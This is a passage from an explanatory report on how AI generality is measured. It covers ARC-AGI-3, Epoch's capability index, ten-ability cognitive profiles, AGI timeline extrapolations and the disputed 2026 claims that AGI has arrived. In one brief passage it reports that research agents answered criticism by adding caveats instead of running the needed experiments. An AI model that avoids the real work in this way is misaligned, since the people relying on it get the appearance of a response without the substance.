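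The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so they test memory over a few hundred actions rather than three weeks. The designers excluded language and specialist knowledge, so the test measures reasoning about unfamiliar rules but not the ability to combine knowledge from different fields, such as a clause in a lease and a fact about electrical loads.

The foundation is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4. According to Faisal, it should appear in the first quarter of 2027 and will test whether a system can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

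## Adding separate abilities into a measure of generality

ARC-AGI-3 tests only some of the abilities a general AI would need, so researchers have to combine the results of many tests to judge how general a system is. They can calculate one overall score or draw up a cognitive profile, which is a set of scores for separate mental abilities, compared with human scores.

### One factor behind many scores

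People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a method for finding out whether a few hidden quantities could explain such a pattern. The simplest version assumes a single common factor:

score of model i on test j = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's level on the factor, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The remainder eᵢⱼ covers everything specific to that model and test. If all scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

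Suppose many models take tests in law, chemistry and programming. Law correlates at 0.72 with chemistry and 0.63 with programming, and chemistry correlates at 0.56 with programming. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for law, 0.8 for chemistry and 0.7 for programming reproduces all three correlations. This is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can nearly always be chosen to fit three correlations. A fourth test provides a better check. If a memory test correlates at 0.45 with law, its loading must be 0.5, so it should correlate at 0.40 with chemistry and 0.35 with programming. If the actual correlations are very different, one factor isn't enough.

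Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the main training on text. Abilities that all correlate so highly with one quantity also tend to correlate with each other, which produces a common factor. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether this pattern indicates general intelligence or only achievement.

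### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI turns the idea of a common factor into a single number for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

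expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b, the slope, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 show what the slope does:

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
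| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a switch to a method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end of the scale are weak evidence of how capable it is.

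The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows some of the models that held the record, with 90% intervals where available.

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
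| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 2026 | 174 |

The first five values come from Epoch AI. Astra's comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the last comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index is little reason to prefer either model.

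Epoch AI reports that the frontier rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later estimate, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, gives 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by November 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of the trend. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that measure, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which agrees with METR's estimate.

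A steady gain of 14 points a year need not mean that underlying capability is growing steadily. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals in the way that degrees Celsius do. The formula supports this objection, because it could be rewritten for a scale on which capability doubles with every 10 ECI points and still predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The straight line would then become exponential growth, and the benchmark data would give no reason to prefer either scale.

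The index is also a poor guide to how far a model is from human ability. Under its formula, a more capable test-taker should do better on every benchmark, but people don't fit this rule. In spring 2026, leading models did far worse than the average human tester on ARC-AGI-3, yet they would surely have beaten most of those testers on graduate-level science, so no single score on the index would describe the testers correctly.

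### Why scores rise together

A common factor isn't necessarily a single ability. For example, among children aged 5 to 15, those with larger feet tend to know more words, because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. Among 10-year-olds alone, most of this correlation disappears.

The amount of training could have the same effect on AI systems. Suppose a model's scores in law and chemistry both depend on how much training it received, and each also depends on a separate skill. If differences in training account for 90% of the variation in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.9, even though the skills are unrelated. Among models with equal training, the correlation would be zero.

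The studies that link abilities to pretraining computation fit this explanation. Better methods also raise many scores at once. Epoch AI estimated, in its work on the method behind the index, that each year developers need only about a sixth of the computation they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, however. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text after pretraining (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Over the same period, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by more than 25 points. Most of that gain probably came from later training, including the reinforcement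 learning that produces reasoning models. Developers apply such training to many subjects, so it could also produce a common factor even if learning one subject didn't improve performance in another.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing models with similar computation and training data, or by training a model in one subject and looking for gains in others, as Huan and colleagues did with mathematics. Their results varied a great deal between subjects and suggest that shared skill is part of the explanation.

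Whatever produces the factor, it covers only the abilities that somebody has tested. Nobody can calculate a loading for memory over three weeks, for example, without a test that lasts that long. A high overall score can therefore hide a weakness in an untested ability. In July 2026, when the record on Epoch AI's index (ECI) was above 162, the company's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the board game benchmark described earlier and concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience, a weakness that the ECI had not revealed.

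### Ten abilities worth ten points each

A cognitive profile starts from a list of the abilities a general intelligence should have, so a missing ability is easier to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and people grade the system by hand, so two graders may give it different scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
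|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Discovering rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mainly invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, parts of perception |
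| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Mainly speech sounds, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but few of those points came from memory or planning. The three memory abilities added two points, both for tasks with images or several kinds of input. Planning added one point, and the rest of on-the-spot reasoning added six. Vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, added ten. Some progress in memory is counted under reading, because Hendrycks and colleagues include the understanding of long documents there.

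Planning is worth only one point, and GPT-5 earned it. The example task is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, counting each travel day in both cities. The traveller must also meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Only London has direct flights to both other cities, so it must come in the middle, and the meeting means that Bucharest must come last. This is much easier than the group trips in MemoryArena, so a model with full marks for planning may still be unable to organise an office move.

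### When a long context replaces long-term memory

Long-term memory storage is the ability to acquire and keep new information. In the example questions, the system must recall the name of someone it met yesterday, or produce a balance sheet in the format a team agreed on earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero and called this deficit perhaps the most significant obstacle to general AI.

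Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a model's other strengths can hide a gap in one ability, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a developer can put a whole codebase or several weeks of messages into the context window, so that the model appears to remember them. This uses one of the ten abilities, working memory, in place of another, long-term memory storage. They object that this is expensive, strains attention and fails for jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real storage might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

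The limit of a few weeks has become less convincing since 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at telling apart near-identical items in texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more than enough for a three-week move, but the objection still holds for an assistant that works for the same firm for years, and for skills that are hard to write down.

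The score of zero also depends on whether the grader accepts stored notes as memory. An assistant with such notes could probably recall a name from the day before, which would earn it at least some of the ten points.

### What each kind of average assumes

Adding up points means taking an arithmetic mean, which treats a point in one ability as a full replacement for a point in another. Other averages make different assumptions. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores as fractions of the maximum, then

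arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero. The minimum takes only the lowest score, so improving any other ability has no effect. The table shows all three measures for GPT-5 and some invented profiles.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
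|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with one point for memory storage | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 5.7 points for every ability | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Full marks except for memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean can give GPT-5 the same score as a system that is mediocre at everything. It also implies that better mathematics could make up for having no memory, but mathematical skill won't help an agent remember to cancel the cleaning contract on day 14. The geometric mean is too sensitive to a single low score. It rises from zero to 49% when the grader awards one point for memory storage, so most of the result depends on one difficult judgement. The minimum is too strict for most practical purposes, because it gives zero to an agent that has no sense of rhythm but can still organise a move.

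Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They say that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. This comparison fits using the lowest score better than the arithmetic mean they use. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

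Some published standards penalise uneven ability by setting a threshold for each task or ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage of ten very different tasks. Completing at least eight would count as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail two completely but could not make up for a third failure by excelling at the others. Google DeepMind's framework is stricter than this test.

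### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two that combine them. The basic faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two are problem solving and social cognition. Executive functions include planning, suppressing unsuitable responses and switching between ways of thinking.

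Burnell and colleagues' list of ten faculties separates learning from memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues combine under storage. An agent that never takes in the request for a step-free entrance has failed at learning, while one that takes it in but forgets it a week later has failed at memory. Burnell and colleagues say the two may be hard to test separately. They also leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. Without speed, GPT-5's total in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework would be 54 out of 90, or 60%.

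Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and come with an independent audit.
2. A representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty of that figure.

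If a system does better than 130 of 200 people on the memory tasks, it is at the 65th percentile for memory. Percentiles make very different tasks comparable, but they don't show how large the gaps between scores are. When people's scores are close together, a small improvement can move a system from the 20th percentile to the 80th.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with some practical tasks, while one above the median in all ten should do well in many. A typical person wouldn't meet the second standard, so a system that did would have a more even profile than most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but it is still well below half.

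Because the protocol tests whole systems, including any built-in tools, the same model can have several profiles. In Codex, for example, Astra can use an experimental feature that keeps notes across context windows and makes earlier windows searchable. Turning this feature off could lower Astra's memory score even though the model's weights would stay the same.

Neither framework has yet led to regular measurements of new models. Burnell and colleagues present three hypothetical profiles and no real ones, and they say that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still lacking. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a score for a 2025 model and doesn't show where AI stands in late 2026.

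### GPT-6 Astra's uneven results

The closest substitute for an up-to-date profile is a list of benchmark results. The table shows some of the results OpenAI published for Astra, except that both ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the standard harness.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
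| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Attacks using recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |

These percentages have no common scale. OSWorld gives partial credit, while ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. Astra's 97.6% in mathematics and 37.1% in genetics don't show that it is worse at genetics, because the genetics questions may be harder. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so the results in different rows may come from different settings.

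The gains over GPT-5.6 Sol are easier to interpret because both models took the same test. They range from less than half a point in the life sciences to more than 50 points in unfamiliar games. Progress was uneven, but the size of a gain also depends on how much room a test leaves for improvement.

In a profile of separate abilities, the score for one ability can depend heavily on which test is used. Astra scored 100% on the first version of ExploitBench and 39% on the second. OpenAI built the second version from flaws discovered in the previous three months because it was concerned that models might have seen the older ones in training. The newer flaws may also be harder, or the scoring stricter, so familiarity may explain only part of the drop.

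Epoch AI's indexes for individual subjects share a common scale. A score of 170 in mathematics means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. That is small compared with the 40 points between GPT-4 and Astra, which supports the idea of a common factor for these two subjects. But both subjects have answers that a program can check, so they are probably more alike than, say, mathematics and social cognition.

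A profile also has to describe one system, and AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Astra, for example, helped formalise and verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof but did not find it. AGI Society also finds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

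Hendrycks and colleagues chose their ten abilities because a century of research had found them in people. That research relied on correlations between people's scores, and a test may measure something different in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is a useful test for people partly because they can hold only a few at a time, and those who hold more tend to do better at other mental tasks. A transformer, however, keeps an exact record of everything in its context window. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 was much better at using long documents.

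Psychologists have a standard condition for comparing two groups fairly, called measurement invariance. People and machines with the same level of an ability should have the same expected score on a test of it:

E(score | ability, person) = E(score | ability, machine)

The ARC-AGI-3 games may violate this condition, because people see a picture while models receive text. A model could then score lower than a human who reasons equally well. Contamination, by contrast, makes a model look better than it is. Researchers can't check the condition directly, since they can only infer ability from test scores, but they can vary the format and see whether the results change. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing each faculty in several formats.

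They also concede that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. If so, scoring a system against a list of human abilities could lower its score for a harmless gap and miss a gap that matters. But both frameworks define general AI as matching what people can do, so human abilities remain the natural place to start.

The objection is strong when testers use a score as a sign of something else, such as using digit lists to estimate general mental capacity, but weak when the test is itself a job that somebody needs done. If the assistant can't remember on Tuesday what the office manager told it on Monday, she has to repeat herself, regardless of how its memory works.

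## Whether these advances show that general AI is near

Even a perfect cognitive profile would describe only today's systems. Predicting when general AI will arrive also requires estimating how hard each gap is to close and whether closing all of them would be enough. One common argument that it will arrive soon is based on the number of missing abilities, and another is based on extrapolating from past growth.

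### Counting the missing abilities

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, start from the ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Khoja co-wrote. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system that has all ten abilities at the level of a well-educated adult is a general AI.
2. GPT-5 already has some of them and lacks only part of the rest.
3. Ordinary research and engineering, plus one breakthrough, can supply what is missing within a few years.

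If all three are true, general AI is a few years away.

Most of the article defends the third premise. Khoja and Hiscott distinguish between ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" such as the pretrained transformer. They then go through the gaps one by one.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | What they think it will take |
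|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%; people average 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely above chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Ordinary engineering |
| Spatial memory | On a test called MindCube, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average | Ordinary engineering |
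| Invented facts | GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual test; Claude models did so far less often | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the largest companies | Ordinary engineering, with higher priority |
| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

Intuitive physics is the weakest part of Khoja and Hiscott's case that ordinary engineering will be enough. Visual reasoning and spatial memory had clearly improved from one generation of models to the next, but intuitive physics had no similar record of improvement. Khoja and Hiscott expect it to improve because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. LeCun thinks it may need a more fundamental advance.

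Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. GPT-5 scored 57%, 30 points higher than GPT-4, and came out 29 months later. At that rate, gaining the 38 points needed to reach 95% would take another 37 months, until September 2028.

However, none of those 30 points came from long-term memory storage. A system that scored zero on storage could reach 90% at most, and one with full marks on everything else would need more than half the storage points to reach the forecast score. The forecast therefore depends on progress in storage, the one gap where past progress can't be used to predict future gains.

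It also requires nearly all the gaps to close. If each of the six in the table had an independent 90% chance of closing by a certain date, the chance of all six closing by then would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The chances are probably related, because a better method can help with several gaps at once. That would make the combined chance higher, but never higher than the chance for the gap least likely to close.

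Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, doubts that memory needs a breakthrough of this kind. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that whether memories are stored in a model's weights or in a written scratchpad is a detail, and that scratchpads have gone "unreasonably far". The tests of learning from experience only partly support him, since the best agent on Continual Learning Bench achieved a quarter of the possible gain.

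The first premise has problems too. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Research judgement may be one of them. None of the ten abilities includes deciding whether an idea deserves another week of work, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at this.

Those agents also show why having all the necessary abilities may not be enough. They had the engineering skill to run new experiments but responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of running them. In the office move, an agent might know the notice period in the cleaning contract and be good at planning, yet never recall it while planning.

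ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because the best systems combine memory, planning and reasoning in its games. But each game lasts a few minutes, and the designers made sure that players could see everything relevant on the screen or discover it by acting.

### Extrapolating from past growth

The argument from trends doesn't need a list of abilities. It runs as follows:

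1. A measure of AI ability has grown at a steady rate for years.
2. It will continue to grow at about that rate.
3. A system is a general AI once the measure reaches a certain value.

The arrival date then follows from arithmetic. If a measure doubles every d days, the time it takes to reach a target is

time = d × log₂(target / present value)

One strength of this approach is that events can prove it wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. If they had been right, METR's 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025, but it hadn't. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, faster than the longer-term rate of every 210 days, but without any very large jump.

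The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the third premise. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which had horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000. The first column of dates uses METR's doubling time since 2023, and the second uses Greenblatt's longer record.

| What would count as general AI | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 210 days |
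|---|---|---|
| 50% success at tasks of one month | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% success at tasks of one month | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 50% success at tasks of one year | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 80% success at tasks of one year | Late 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The dates are almost five years apart, although every row starts from the same model. No measurement can show which row is right, because METR's tasks don't define a task length at which an agent becomes general. For example, an agent could complete a programming project that would take a person a year and still be unable to organise an office move.

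A measure can also stop working before it reaches the target. METR already considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its older tasks. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to almost 100% in six months, so its trend can't be extrapolated further.

This steep rise may partly reflect developers' spending on one test. According to a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computation in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2. He sees this as an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. By December 2025, the top scores had risen to between 40% and 50%.

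Training for one test can't explain all of the measured progress, because Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks and implies about the same growth as METR's time horizon. But both measures consist largely of tasks with answers that a program can check. Progress on those tasks would raise both measures even if AI got no better at work that depends on judgement.

### Whether the first steps lead to the goal

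An older objection to both arguments is that success at the easy part of a problem doesn't show that the rest will be similar. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised it against early AI research, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made it again more recently. An agent that completes the first step of the office move by booking the movers on day 3 may still be unable to cope when the internet provider postpones on day 9.

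The objection, applied to current AI, is that improving language models may never lead to general AI. Chollet took this view in 2024, when he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026, but it predates the first reasoning models. Brockman disagrees. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said in April 2026 that the debate over how far text models can go was over, and that they would reach AGI.

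People who think general AI is near usually answer sceptics by listing skills that critics once said AI could not acquire. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves, but within two years a reasoning model rivalled the best classical planners. ARC Prize expected that the number of actions an agent needs would keep distinguishing people from AI, but Astra then completed nearly all levels in fewer actions than the human baseline.

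These cases count against critics who said which skill was missing and why the method couldn't produce it. They don't refute the general objection, because a system may pass a test that turns out to require less intelligence than people thought. Chess is the classic example, since programs learned to play it well without general intelligence.

A new test of the same ability that a system's developers could not prepare for can distinguish the two explanations. If Astra and its successors do well on ARC-AGI-4 from the start, the success on ARC-AGI-3 will look more like a general skill. If scores begin near zero again and rise only after the format becomes public, the objection will be stronger.

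The meaning of "language model" has also changed since 2024, which makes the dispute less clear-cut. Developers have added reinforcement learning, retained reasoning, tools and notes. Chollet could have been right that predicting text was not enough even if Brockman is right that systems built on text models will reach general AI.

### Weighing a result with Bayes' rule

A new result is evidence that general AI is near only to the extent that it would have been less likely otherwise. Bayes' rule makes this exact. In terms of odds, it says

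new odds = old odds × P(result if near) / P(result if not near)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Before using the rule, a person has to define "near". It could mean, for example, that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

As an illustration, suppose someone gives a 30% probability that general AI is near, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. A result that is three times as likely if general AI is near as if it is not raises the odds to 1.29, a probability of 56%. A result that is only 1.2 times as likely raises them to 0.51, a probability of 34%.

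| What could have produced a high score | P(result if near) | P(result if not near) | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general skill | 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| General skill or training for the test | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |

Both rows assume the same score. The difference lies in how easily developers could have achieved it without getting closer to general AI.

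Chollet said in spring 2026 that any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That suggests a high ratio. But he also told Fast Company that he expected developers to treat ARC-AGI-3 as they had treated ARC-AGI-2, at greater expense. If he thought scores were likely to rise in any case, the ratio should be closer to 1.

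The low number of actions is better evidence than the score alone because it surprised the foundation. A surprising result like this should get a higher ratio than one everyone expected.

Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability that general AI is near from 30% to 79%. But if both came from the same improvement in training, the second would add very little to the first. Many of the impressive results of 2026 are not independent, because they came from a few models and from mathematics, code and games, where training can use exact feedback.

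Failures are also evidence about whether general AI is near. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. If such a failure is half as likely when general AI is near as when it isn't, it lowers the estimate from 56% back to 39%. A person who updates only on company announcements will miss most evidence of this kind, because companies rarely announce what their models can't do.

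### The claims of arrival in September 2026

Two executives have gone further and said general AI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left it to users to decide whether the model qualified. Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. In the interview with Stratechery, recorded before the release, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

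It is unclear which threshold Jensen Huang had in mind when he said AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but AGI Society found no specific definition or test in his statement. OpenAI also has a stricter definition, which Todd quotes: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, writing earlier in 2026, thought AI clearly fell short of this because employers would still prefer a person for most jobs.

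Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra, but he did not define AGI. In March, the podcast host Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology business and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI". Few researchers accept this definition (Fortune, 2026). If AGI had arrived by March, Astra can't have been its arrival in September, so Huang must have either changed his definition or decided that his March claim was wrong.

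He also has a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Aguilera Briones sensibly concludes that profiting from a definition or verdict doesn't make it false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester thinks that AGI has arrived at a barely competent level, and accuses independent critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts.

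AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over the decades and concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The Next Web reports that Mike Knoop of ARC Prize reached a similar conclusion from a single test, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

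Researchers who helped establish the term AGI disagree. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. This standard exceeds human ability, so a system could fall short of it and still be as general as a person. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

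| Who | Position | What they mean by general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Personally thinks it is here | Systems generally smarter than humans, according to The Next Web |
| Huang | Here | None given in September; in March, an AI that builds a $1 billion business |
| Agüera y Arcas | Here since the first large language models | An open-ended range of tasks |
| Chollet and Knoop | Not enough evidence | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human |
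| Marcus | Not here | At least eight of ten demanding tasks |
| Goertzel | Not here | A wide range of abilities, including creativity |
| Bach | Not here | Learning and reasoning far better than people from far less reading |
| LeCun | Language models are the wrong foundation for planning | His argument concerns the method, not a threshold |

Most of the people in the table would agree about what Astra can do, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Aguilera Briones expects them to keep disagreeing however much evidence about capability accumulates. He is probably right about the broad definitions, but Chollet's and Marcus's definitions each specify results that would change the verdict.

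### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They say that four of the tasks can be expected of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four reach the limits of the most capable people.

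| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
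| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus and Brundage don't require one identical system to do all the tasks. They allow some tailoring, using about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work per task, but rule out ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges decides. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robot hardware.

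If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. But in January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. On a related Metaculus question, however, the forecast was 96% that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.

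The rule of eight sets a very high standard. A system that could do every task on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would complete six. It would still need two of the remaining four, and hardly any person could do even one of those. Forrester reasonably says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

Success would therefore be strong evidence. Failure would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a system as capable as a typical skilled adult would almost certainly fail, and so would a much narrower one.

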